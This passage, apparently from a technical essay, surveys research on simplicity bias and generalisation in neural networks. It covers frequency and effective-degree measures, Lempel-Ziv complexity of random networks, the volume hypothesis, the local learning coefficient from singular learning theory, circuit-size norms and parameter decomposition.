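The definition works for simple polynomials but not for ReLU networks or sine waves. If M_k is the largest value of the kth derivative between 0 and 1, and d is the order of the highest derivative that isn't zero everywhere, x² scores 0.8 and x³ scores 1.125. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces, so the function's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and no such network can score above 1. Telgarsky's sawtooth with 1,024 pieces scores 0.999, which makes it simpler than x³. For a sine wave, d doesn't exist.

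Chang and colleagues use the definition only to motivate a measure that they can compute on real models. They split each image into low, middle and high frequencies, where low means gradual changes in brightness and high means fine detail. They then blend one band at a time between two images, leaving the rest of the image alone, and record the output's variation for each band. Their measure of simplicity is

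ratio = sensitivity to low frequencies / sensitivity to high frequencies

They applied it to versions of CLIP that had been trained further on image classification. They made some versions simpler by rounding the ReLU's sharp corner. A number β sets the amount of rounding, with β = 1 giving the ordinary ReLU and lower values giving a smoother function. The table gives results for a version with a 50-layer image network. The CIFAR column is an average over three test sets of small photographs. The wildlife column is an F1 score averaged over familiar and new camera locations. The last column is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered slightly using the model's gradients.

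| β | Ratio | CIFAR | Wildlife cameras | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 90.7% | 34.9% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 91.0% | 36.6% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 91.8% | 36.5% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 92.1% | – | 78.6% | 26.6% |

The best β is different for each task. More simplicity improves results on ordinary photographs but makes them much worse under this kind of attack, so whether simpler models generalise better depends on the test. The older measure, total variation, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 for all these models, so it would not have shown the change.

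However, Chang and colleagues judged the two measures by whether they followed β because they assumed that smoothing makes a model simpler, and the table isn't evidence for that assumption. The ratio also depends heavily on training. On CIFAR-10 images, it was about 0.8 for the original 50-layer network and 1.1 for a 101-layer one. After further training on CIFAR-10, it rose to 1.59 for the 50-layer network and fell to 0.57 for the 101-layer one. In the deeper network, the ratio also didn't rise steadily as β fell.

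### Effective degree as a measure and a penalty

Zhang and colleagues developed effective degree, a measure that uses polynomials fitted along lines between data points instead of derivatives. The fit uses Chebyshev polynomials, which keep it numerically stable. If c_k is the coefficient of the degree-k polynomial, effective degree is Σ k·|c_k|, averaged over many lines. A normalised version divides by Σ |c_k|. Doubling a function's outputs roughly doubles effective degree but leaves the normalised version almost unchanged.

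Zhang and colleagues prove that any polynomial keeps its degree, with probability one, when it is examined only along a random line. For example, on the line from (0, 0) to (a, b), the function x₁x₂ becomes ab·α², where α is the position along the line, which has degree 2 unless a or b is zero.

Across 18-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, the better of two versions of effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 from 30% of the cases first memorised its examples and only later got new cases right. Its effective degree rose during memorisation, peaked around the time the error on new cases dropped, and then fell, while the total size of its weights kept growing.

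Because effective degree has a gradient, training can minimise it directly:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · effective degree

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Model and test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.8% | 90.8% |
| larger transformer, ImageNet | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| the same, with a stronger training recipe | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, average of five unusual image sets | 44.0% | 45.3% |
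| BERT, textual inference | 70.3% | 71.1% |

The gain for BERT, a language model, is smaller than the variation between runs. The penalty makes training take 1.6 to 2 times as long, but the extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain on CIFAR-10, because a rival method that also roughly doubles the computation reached only 87.9%. The gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues drew the lines between images of random noise instead of photographs, so simplicity helped only on inputs near the real data.

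The penalty differs slightly from the measure. For the measure, Zhang and colleagues fitted polynomials of degree up to 40 at 200 points on each line. The penalty on the larger tasks used degree 3 and four points, and for classifiers two of those points used the correct labels instead of the network's outputs. Good results with this penalty show that discouraging sharp bends helps, but they are weaker evidence for the detailed measure. The unnormalised version is computed from probabilities, so a network can look more complex just because it is more confident. Multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by ten leaves its top choice the same for every image, but it makes the probabilities switch more abruptly, which raises the effective degree.

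### Compressing a table of outputs

To measure a function's description length, researchers first list its outputs in a fixed order. A function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so this list is a string of 128 bits. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis compressed such strings in their 2018 work on the map from weights to functions, using a Lempel-Ziv measure that reads through the string and counts patterns that have not appeared before. The count is very low for a string of zeros and high for a random string.

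The compressed length depends on the order of the inputs as well as on the function. With three bits in the usual counting order, copying the first bit gives 00001111 and parity gives 01101001. If the inputs are listed as 000, 100, 101, 001, 110, 010, 011, 111, copying the first bit gives 01101001 instead. The usual defense of counting order is that it takes a few words to state, while a scrambled order of 128 inputs takes hundreds of bits, so choosing it is no more arbitrary than choosing Python over a language with a random table built in.

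A compressor is also a crude substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, but it gives an upper bound, so it errs mainly by overestimating complexity. Functions that networks compute often are therefore simple if they compress well, though some of the rare functions that compress badly may have short programs that the compressor missed. This argument is weaker for 128-bit strings than for long ones, since the bound has to include the decompressor, which is longer than 128 bits. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports similar results with other complexity measures, which is some evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Lempel-Ziv.

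### What random weights compute

If random weights produce a function f with probability P(f), then f has a code of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits, and its shortest description can't be much longer. This gives the Levin bound from earlier, P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c). In experiments, a compressed length has to stand in for K(f), and its scale may differ from the true one, so the bound becomes

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

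where a and b depend on the map from weights to functions but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues found this exponential decline in ReLU networks on seven-bit inputs, and it hardly depended on how they sampled the weights. They therefore couldn't weaken the bias towards simple functions to test whether it, or some other property of the networks, was responsible for good generalisation.

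In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, whose journal version appeared in 2025, Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis varied it by replacing the ReLU with tanh, which squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh network has two regimes, depending on the spread of its random weights, σw. In the ordered regime, where σw is small, each layer brings similar inputs closer together. In the chaotic regime, each layer moves them further apart, and after many layers inputs that differ in one bit can have unrelated outputs. They sampled networks with ten layers of 40 units, drawing 100 million sets of weights for values of σw from 1, near the border between the regimes, to 8, far into the chaotic regime.

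There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, about 3 × 10³⁸, so 100 million uniform draws would almost certainly never pick the same one twice. A function that appears ten times in a sample of that size is about 10³¹ times as probable as the average function. The sampling therefore measures P(f) only for the most probable functions, and the rest of the curve is extrapolated.

The number of functions also matters, because roughly 2^K functions have complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions at complexity K changes as

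2^K · 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

With α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.8, a level 100 bits higher is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. So a slightly weaker bias is enough to make a random network almost always compute a complex function.

Mingard and colleagues observed both cases. At σw = 1, probability was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At σw = 8, nearly all draws gave complex functions. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function at σw = 8, but each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The claim that random networks favour simple functions can therefore mean that any particular simple function is more probable than a typical complex one, or that a random network will probably compute a simple function. The first was true in both kinds of network.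 The second was true in neither, because a chaotic network was very unlikely to compute a simple function and simple functions had no overall majority even at σw = 1.

### From random weights to trained networks

The same group then trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. For simple target functions, networks that started at σw = 1 made far fewer test errors than those that started at σw = 8. The σw = 1 networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 networks usually learned a more complex one. For very complex targets, both did badly.

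Changing σw also changes the point from which gradient descent starts, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the bias in P(f) causes the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the outcome of training without using gradient descent. By Bayes' rule, after m training examples a function's probability is roughly proportional to

P(f) · (1 − ε)^m

where ε is the share of all inputs on which f differs from the target. The second factor is the chance that f gets every training example right. For a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs, it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. The researchers grouped functions by complexity, multiplied the two factors using the five most accurate functions in each group, and compared the result with 1,000 training runs. The prediction matched the main trends for targets of different complexity, training sets of different sizes and both values of σw. In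 these small networks, then, the bias of random weights largely determines how complex a function training finds. The match concerns levels of complexity, and doesn't show that training finds each individual function as often as random sampling would.

For images, they trained larger tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error again rose with σw, and also with depth, which pushes a network further into the chaotic regime. Because nobody can list a network's output on every possible image, they replaced Lempel-Ziv with the critical sample ratio, an estimate of how densely the boundaries between classes lie around the data. This ratio measures variation, so the image results support a related claim about functions that change little, while the evidence for the link to short descriptions comes from the seven-bit experiments.

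### A bias that needs no neural network

A similar bias can arise in systems that are not neural networks. In *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor*, Fink exactly solved a system in which each node computes a randomly chosen Boolean function of all the nodes in the layer below. With two inputs there are 16 possible functions, and a single random node computes each with probability 1/16, about 6%. When that node instead takes its inputs from two other random nodes, the probabilities of the constant functions "always true" and "always false" rise to 17% each, while the probability of copying a particular input falls to 4%. With two more layers, the constants reach 31% each. As the number of layers grows further, the probability that the machine computes a constant approaches 1.

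In these machines, a function's probability depends only on the number of ones in its truth table. Exclusive-or and copying one of two inputs each have two ones among their four entries, so they are equally likely at every depth, although copying is simpler by most standards. Fink measures simplicity by the number of bits needed to state how many ones the table has and then identify it among the tables with that many ones. The two functions are equally simple by this measure.

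The same effect can make a bias towards lopsided tables look like a bias towards short programs. By Fink's formula, a 128-entry table with three ones can be described in at most about 25 bits, while one with 64 ones can take up to about 131. Lopsided tables also compress well, so a plot of probability against compressed length would slope downward even for a network biased only towards lopsided tables. A stricter test would compare functions with the same number of ones, and it would find no remaining bias in Fink's machines.

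### Random sampling against gradient descent

According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent finds weights that generalise mainly because such weights take up most of the space of weights that fit the training data. The direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the training data, then test it on new examples. Peleg and Hein (2024) did this with up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang (2026) used a method from molecular physics on larger training sets and found support for the hypothesis.

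*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, covers the sizes in between. The networks classify images of digits or clothes into ten classes, and every weight is either +1 or −1. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, too many to try every combination, so the researchers estimated how many combinations have each pair of training and test accuracies. Their algorithm moves between combinations by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps an estimate of how common each pair of accuracies is, raises that estimate each time it visits the pair, and favours moves towards pairs with low estimates. Once it visits all pairs equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The slowest run took 645 hours.

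The table covers the smallest architecture. It compares the test accuracy after gradient descent with the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors, which random sampling would almost always give.

| Images | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
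| digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results. The advantage does generally shrink when measured in percentage points, but it never disappears, and for a deeper network on digits it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. The ratio of random sampling's error rate to gradient descent's was higher with 600 examples than with 30 for all three architectures on digits, but it fell on clothes.

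Even so, random sampling reached 75% accuracy on digits, where guessing would give 10%. Most of the accuracy at 600 examples was therefore available without gradient descent, but at 30 examples gradient descent supplied more than half of the improvement over guessing. This fits the view of Mingard and colleagues that simplicity bias explains why large networks generalise at all. They accept that gradient descent may add useful biases that make networks generalise better, and suspect that such biases account for much of the progress in models like GPT-4.

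The sampling experiment measured accuracy but not simplicity. Pakman and colleagues attribute the large volume of good solutions to simplicity bias, but they didn't check whether the sampled networks computed simpler functions than the rest. The experiment also used networks restricted to two weight values, which may behave differently from ordinary ones.

### More data can change the preferred feature

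A bias towards simplicity doesn't commit a network to one function, because a more complex function may fit the data better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a two-part code for the training labels. Using model p for N examples costs on average

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that remain once the model has made its prediction. The first cost is paid once, while the second grows with the data. A complex model with cost L₂ and D₂ overtakes a simple one with L₁ and D₁ at

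N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂)

Suppose a network could classify images by colour, by shape or by a hidden watermark, at these costs:

| Feature | L | D | Total for 1,000 examples | For 10,000 | For 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| shape | 1,000 | 0.2 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| watermark | 5,000 | 0.05 | 5,050 | 5,500 | 10,000 |

Colour gives the shortest code up to 3,000 examples, shape from 3,000 to about 26,700, and the watermark beyond that. If only shape works outside the training set, adding data makes the network reliable after 3,000 examples and unreliable again after about 26,700.

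To test this, Marty and colleagues made images of handwritten digits and labelled them as above or below 5 according to the digit's shape. The digit's colour also tended to match the label. In some versions, so did a small pattern in the last column of pixels, drawn from a bank of random patterns that a network would have to memorise. They estimated L for each feature by prequential coding, as with epiplexity, on data where only that feature was informative. They then trained new networks on mixed datasets of many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time to see which affected accuracy most.

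Networks switched from colour to shape, and from shape to watermark, at close to the predicted sizes. Across all the versions, predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. A noisier colour signal made the first switch happen earlier, and a larger bank of patterns delayed the second. Real networks switched gradually, relying on both features near the switching point, whereas the theory covers only models that use one feature.

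Measuring L by prequential coding means that a simple feature is one that this type of network learns from few examples. Although this comes close to calling "simple" whatever training prefers, Marty and colleagues' prediction could have failed, because they measure each feature separately and then predict which one the network will favor when both are available. L also depends on the learner. They point out that earlier training on varied data could already have supplied part of the information needed for a complex feature, so a pretrained network might switch to that feature sooner.

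### When the simple feature is the wrong one

The most practical objection to simplicity as a goal is that shortcuts are often simple. Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on images that join a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label. Networks trained with and without the penalty both scored about 99.9%. Randomising the digit reduced accuracy to 48%, while randomising the photograph had no effect, so both networks had ignored the vehicles. The penalty would not help an engineer who wanted a vehicle classifier.

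One reply is that the simple feature is often the right one. In the CLIP experiment, the penalty raised accuracy on all five unusual image sets, including sketches and photographs chosen to be difficult. Another reply is that the two-part code explains when a network should drop a shortcut. The network stops using colour because colour predicts some labels wrongly, and encoding those errors eventually takes more bits than learning the shape. In the joined images, the digit takes fewer bits to learn than the vehicle and almost never predicts the wrong label. D₁ − D₂ is then close to zero, so the switching point is either extremely distant or doesn't exist, and more images of the same kind won't change the result. To change it, the training set would need images in which the digit and the vehicle indicate different labels.

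## Simplicity of the program held in the weights

Measures based on outputs assign equal simplicity to any two networks that compute the same function. Artemy, the reader who had questioned the idea of an effective program, suggested also describing learning as a search for simple functions. Furman replied that this loses something crucial, because two networks that compute the same function and have the same loss can still have different gradients.

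Two settings of a network's weights can compute the same function but train differently. For example, suppose a network with two weights outputs w₁w₂x, and its loss on a single example with input 1 and target 1 is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². With weights (0, 0) or (1, 0), it outputs zero for every input, so the loss is also the same. The slope of the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ for the first weight and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁ for the second. At (0, 0) both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes the weights. At (1, 0) the second slope is −1, so training raises w₂ and soon fits the example.

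Furman also claims that every notion of a function's simplicity is defined in terms of its implementations. That is true of Kolmogorov complexity and circuit depth, but not of sensitivity or frequency.

There are also good reasons to talk about functions. A commenter pointed out that the claim that networks generalise well is about the learned function, and test accuracy does depend only on outputs. A function also has an exact definition, which an effective program still lacks. Furman accepts much of this. He thinks networks do well on real tasks because the learner favours simple solutions and real tasks tend to have them. The second reason is a fact about the world, so he thinks it needs a measure of simplicity that doesn't refer to networks, such as Kolmogorov complexity. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since whether a finished network works depends on its function,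 while how training got there depends on the implementation.

### Weights that make no difference

A network with a simple effective program leaves some of its weights unused. This makes the network degenerate, meaning that its weights can change in some directions without changing its outputs. The simplest example is a dead neuron, a ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input in the data, so small changes to its weights don't affect the network's outputs. Furman also mentions low-rank weights and redundant structure.

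We can count these directions in the two networks for addition modulo 5 from the background section, which have 300 adjustable numbers each. In the table network, each of the 25 answers has its own unit, so small changes to the weights can alter the answers in 25 independent ways.

In the rule network, suppose that each of the 22 idle units has a bias of −1, so that it is dead. Their 264 numbers then have no effect. We also move the two thresholds from 4 and 5 to 4.25 and 4.75 and double the output weights that go with them. This leaves every answer unchanged but keeps those two units away from the point where the ReLU bends. The remaining 36 numbers affect the answers through only 16 independent combinations:

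- The first unit adds a value for the first number to a value for the second. That gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 combinations, because raising all the first values and lowering all the second by the same amount cancels out.
- The other two units are active only when the sum is 5 or more, so both numbers must be between 1 and 4. That adds 4 + 4 − 1 = 7.

The two networks give the same answers with the same number of weights, but the table network has 25 sensitive directions and the rule network has 16.

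### The local learning coefficient

Counting directions isn't always enough, because a loss can be flat to different degrees. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate weights, measures volume instead. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

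where c is a constant and m is a whole number. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. Scherlis's local volume, described earlier, is the volume at one chosen tolerance, whereas λ is the rate at which the volume changes with the tolerance.

Take the loss w₁² + w₂². The weights with a loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. Now take w₁²w₂², the squared error of the two-weight network above when the input is 1 and the target is 0. The loss is at most ε wherever |w₁w₂| ≤ √ε, which is a cross-shaped region along the two axes. Inside the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

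4√ε · (1 + ½ ln 1/ε)

so λ = ½ and m = 2.

| ε | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Area for w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 |

All the second derivatives of w₁²w₂² are zero at the origin, so counting sensitive directions by curvature there finds none. But the volume of weights with loss below a threshold still shrinks as the threshold is lowered, and λ measures how fast.

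If a loss curves upwards in k directions and is exactly flat in the rest, λ is k/2. With squared error on all 25 pairs, the loss curves upwards in 25 directions for the table network and 16 for the rule network, so their λs are 12.5 and 8.

### Why Bayesian learning favours a low λ

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution φ over all settings of the weights and updates it on the data. After n examples, the probability that remains in a region of weights depends on the region's free energy:

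F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw

where L(w) is the average loss and the integral runs over the region. Lower free energy means more probability. Near a solution with loss L, Watanabe's formula gives approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The second term comes from the volume of weights with near-minimal loss. After n examples, weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum contribute little. The remaining volume is roughly n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

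The table and rule networks fit the data equally well, so they differ only in the second term. After 10,000 noisy examples, the difference of 4.5 in λ makes the region around the rule network more probable than the region around the table network by a factor of 10,000^4.5, or 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. A Bayesian learner can therefore distinguish between two implementations of the same function.

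When the losses differ, more data can reverse the preference, as with the two-part code for labels in the previous section. If one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's but its λ is 10 lower, it has the lower free energy up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n. Murfet and Troiani (2025) warn in *Programs as Singularities* that the terms this approximation omits may also matter, particularly when the models are programs.

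Furman warns that it can become a tautology to say learning has a simplicity bias because it favours a low λ, since a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior favours volume by construction. As with random weights, the conclusion needs a separate measure of simplicity, such as how far one can compress the network, how its program is organised, or how many operations it needs.

### Does λ predict compression?

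Nobody can calculate the exact λ of a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, they take many small steps that combine the gradient with random noise. The aim is to draw weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The number β sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and γ keeps it near w*. The estimate is then

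λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

In a bowl with k curved directions, and with γ small enough to ignore, the average excess loss is k/(2nβ), so the estimate is k/2, which is the correct value. Flat directions add nothing to the estimate because the sampler can move along them without raising the loss.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, compared this estimate with how well Pythia models tolerate rounding of their weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with copies saved at many stages of training. They tested models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, rounding every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5. A model that needs more values is harder to compress.

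Within each model, that number rose with the estimated λ during training. The relation was nearly linear over a large range of training stages, with an R² of at least 0.98 after the researchers excluded some points from the fit. Other kinds of compression tracked λ less closely. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones showed mostly the same trend, although the largest model levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave curves too uneven to compare with λ.

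This is some evidence that λ measures more than Bayesian preference, but it is weaker than it looks from the straight lines. Both quantities rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither explained the other. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. A stronger test would compare models that are at the same stage of training but differ in λ.

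The theory also doesn't quite predict what they measured. Their formula for the bits needed per weight is

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. The number of rounding values is 2^b, so the formula makes its logarithm, and not the number itself, proportional to λ. Over a narrow range the two can look alike.

The formula is derived by comparing volumes. Urdshals and colleagues describe this comparison as a stand-in for the real condition, which is that the rounded weights stay within the low-loss region. For example, if the loss is w₁² and a second weight w₂ has no effect, then λ is ½ and d is 2, so for ε = 2⁻¹⁶ the formula gives 4 bits per weight. But w₁ has to stay within 2⁻⁸ of its best value, which takes about 8 bits, and a grid with the same spacing for every weight uses as many bits for w₂. A cleverer code could save those extra bits by skipping w₂.

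The absolute values of the estimates are also doubtful, since they are in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. If a model with a billion weights had a λ of 500, the formula would give less than a millionth of a bit per weight at the tolerance of 0.5, which is absurd for rounding. Urdshals and colleagues list these unrealistic values among the method's problems, as well as its sensitivity to β. The only value of β with a theoretical justification, 1/log n, made their sampling unstable. They therefore compare only different stages of the same model, with the same settings throughout, and hope that the errors affect each stage alike.

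A proof by Urdshals and colleagues gives a more direct link to description length. It shows that a sender and a receiver who share an architecture can encode n examples with about λ log n more than the ideal length. But the result comes close to the tautology, because the code gives short codewords to distributions that take up a large volume of weights.

### Degeneracy in a toy machine

Murfet and Troiani study a case in which the program is known exactly. They start with a Turing machine, which has a table of rules giving the symbol to write, the state to enter and the direction to move for each combination of a symbol and an internal state. A second machine carries out these rules but misreads each entry with some probability. These probabilities can vary continuously, as weights do, so every ordinary machine becomes a point in a space where it has a loss and a λ.

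One of their machines accepts strings of A's and B's that contain at least one A. It has six rules, and there are 30 possible misreadings that each alter one entry. They ran it for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB. In 24 of the 30 cases, a single misreading never changed the answer. Of the other six, three affected only the string BA, so together they contribute one sensitive direction. The loss therefore curves in only four of the 30 directions. One of the four corresponds to misreading a clearly necessary rule, which keeps the machine in its accepting state when it reads an A.

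A program's organisation also affects how misreadings combine. If a machine sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with separate rules, a misreading in one set of rules can't affect inputs in the other group, so the mixed second derivatives of the loss between the two sets of rules are zero. Murfet and Troiani conclude that the shape of the loss around a program reflects the program's internal structure. They support this with examples because there is no general definition of internal structure to test it against.

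Their results also show that a low λ needn't mean a short program. If a machine still gives the right answers after any C misreadings, then

λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

where d is the number of possible misreadings. For the 24 harmless ones above, C is 1, so λ is at most 6 if only those can occur, whereas the general limit would be 12. Tolerance of errors therefore lowers the limit on λ, and programs often achieve it by being longer. A machine that does each calculation three times and takes a majority vote has more rules than one that calculates once. Whether its λ really falls depends on which misreadings one allows, because the extra rules add directions of their own and the voting step can fail too. Still, a low λ may indicate robustness as easily as brevity.

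λ also depends on which inputs the loss covers. Suppose the training data for addition modulo 5 contain only the five sums that begin with 1. Each of the two networks then has five sensitive directions and a λ of 2.5, although one still stores a table and the other still applies a rule.

The coefficient λ also depends on the language in which the program is written. Murfet and Troiani note that a second machine with built-in shortcuts could recognise part of a program and look up the answer without running it, and the loss would then no longer reflect any structure in that part. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but Murfet and Troiani know of no similar theorem for the shape of the loss, and they doubt that we should expect each program to have a single correct geometry. λ is also a single number for the whole network, so, unlike methods that split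 the weights into components, it can't show which parts do what.

### From the size of the weights to the size of a circuit

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects weights to programs without using volume. It considers functions that a circuit working on bits can approximate to within ε using at most c · ε^(−γ) gates. For example, if γ = 3, the circuit can use up to 1,000,000 · c gates to approximate the function to within 0.01.

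When γ is greater than 2, the set of such functions becomes convex, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. Jacot calls this regime "harder than Monte Carlo", after the method of averaging random samples, which needs about 1/ε² samples for an error of ε. Because the set is convex, he can define a norm, a single number that measures how large a circuit a function needs across all levels of accuracy.

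Jacot then defines a second norm for ResNets, which are networks with residual connections. A function's ResNet norm is the smallest weighted sum of absolute parameter values among the ResNets that compute it. He shows that each norm bounds the other almost tightly. Fitting the data with the smallest possible ResNet norm therefore gives a function whose circuit size is "within a power of 2 of being optimal", so if 1,000 gates are enough to fit the data, the guarantee allows for about a million.

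This avoids the tautology, because the number of gates in a circuit doesn't depend on how training works. It also explains how a sum over weights can be informative about programs, even though rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights without changing the function. The norm is the minimum of that sum over all weights that give the same function. But the theorem describes the network with the smallest norm, which ordinary training may not find. The convexity is a property of the set of functions, so it doesn't imply that the loss is convex in the weights, which are what gradient descent adjusts. The minimum also measures the simplicity of the function, in terms of its smallest circuit, and a particular trained network can compute that function far less efficiently.

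A second guarantee starts from the data. Suppose that a simple neural program generated the examples, meaning a short program in a language whose programs translate into network weights. Some network that fits all the data then has a short description, say of K bits, even if it has many weights, because repeated or zero weights take few bits to state. Suppose also that the learner picks the network with the shortest description that fits all N examples. A standard counting argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new inputs on which this network is wrong is at most

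((K + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N

A network that is wrong on at least a share ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). Fewer than 2^(K + 1) networks have descriptions of K bits or fewer, so with enough examples, it is unlikely that any of these networks with an error of ε or more fits them all. For K = 1,000 and N = 100,000, any such network that fits all the examples is wrong on at most 0.7% of inputs, with 99% confidence.

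The learner needs to find the shortest network that fits the data, but doesn't need to know the program. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes, and for some programs no feasible search will succeed.

### Solutions that gradient descent can't find

Pseudorandom functions, which look random to anyone without a secret key, are the clearest case. Furman points out that the weights of a large enough network can hold such a function and its key. A Bayesian learner's prior gives that network some probability, and the learner would need few examples to find it. If the program is known and the key has 128 bits, each yes-or-no example rules out about half of the remaining keys, so somewhat more than 128 examples are enough to identify the right one.

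SGD can't do the same. It takes a feasible number of steps, and under the cryptographic assumptions mentioned earlier, no efficient method can learn these functions from examples. The guarantee for the shortest network covers these functions, so no efficient training method can achieve it in every case.

A solution can therefore be highly degenerate, with a low λ, and still be one that SGD can't find. The free energy formula compares regions of weights as if the learner had already searched all of them. SGD starts at one point and follows the local gradient, which gives no useful direction when the target is a pseudorandom function. Parity over a hidden subset of bits presents the same difficulty, so the problem isn't limited to cryptography.

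Furman still thinks there is a good chance that a Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story" of how networks learn. The rest includes the order in which a network learns things. A Bayesian learner ends up with the same probabilities whatever order the examples come in, but in SGD, what a network has already learned affects what it can learn next, as with the staircase functions described earlier. Furman cites work on "leap complexity", which concerns how large a step a network can take in training beyond what it has already learned. Two solutions with the same λ can therefore have very different chances of appearing if training can reach one in small steps and the other only in one large step.

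## Measuring a mechanism found inside the network

The local learning coefficient gives a single number for a whole network. To measure the simplicity or structure of the method behind a particular answer, researchers can instead look for the parts of the network that produce the answer and count them. This count describes the implementation that training produced, whereas Kolmogorov complexity and circuit depth describe the shortest program and the shallowest circuit that could compute the same function.

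The count also depends on how researchers treat the parts they leave out. Removing a part or overwriting its value is called ablation. Ten parts may give the right answer when all the others are held at their average values, but fail when half of the others are switched off. A mechanism's size is therefore informative only together with the type of ablation and the remaining accuracy.

### Splitting the weights into components

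In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat a network's weights as one long list of numbers and split it into components, lists of the same length that add up to the original. They expect a network to use only some of its mechanisms on any one input. If one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should affect answers that use this fact but not others, even if the mechanism extends over many neurons and several layers.

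Their aim is to minimise mechanistic description length, which depends on how many components an input needs and how complicated they are. They measure complexity by rank. A rank-one matrix takes one weighted sum of its inputs and writes it in one fixed direction, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. The cost of an input x is

cost(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) · Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where P_c,l is the part of component c that belongs to weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on x and 0 if not.

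Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), trains the components with three losses:

- Faithfulness is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- Minimality is the difference between the network's output and the output of the k most important components alone. APD estimates importance from gradients.
- Simplicity is a smooth stand-in for the total rank of the active components, since gradient descent can't minimise a whole number directly.

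APD therefore trains the components so that all of them together match the weights and the active ones alone reproduce the output. Both matches can be approximate, because the three losses trade off against each other.

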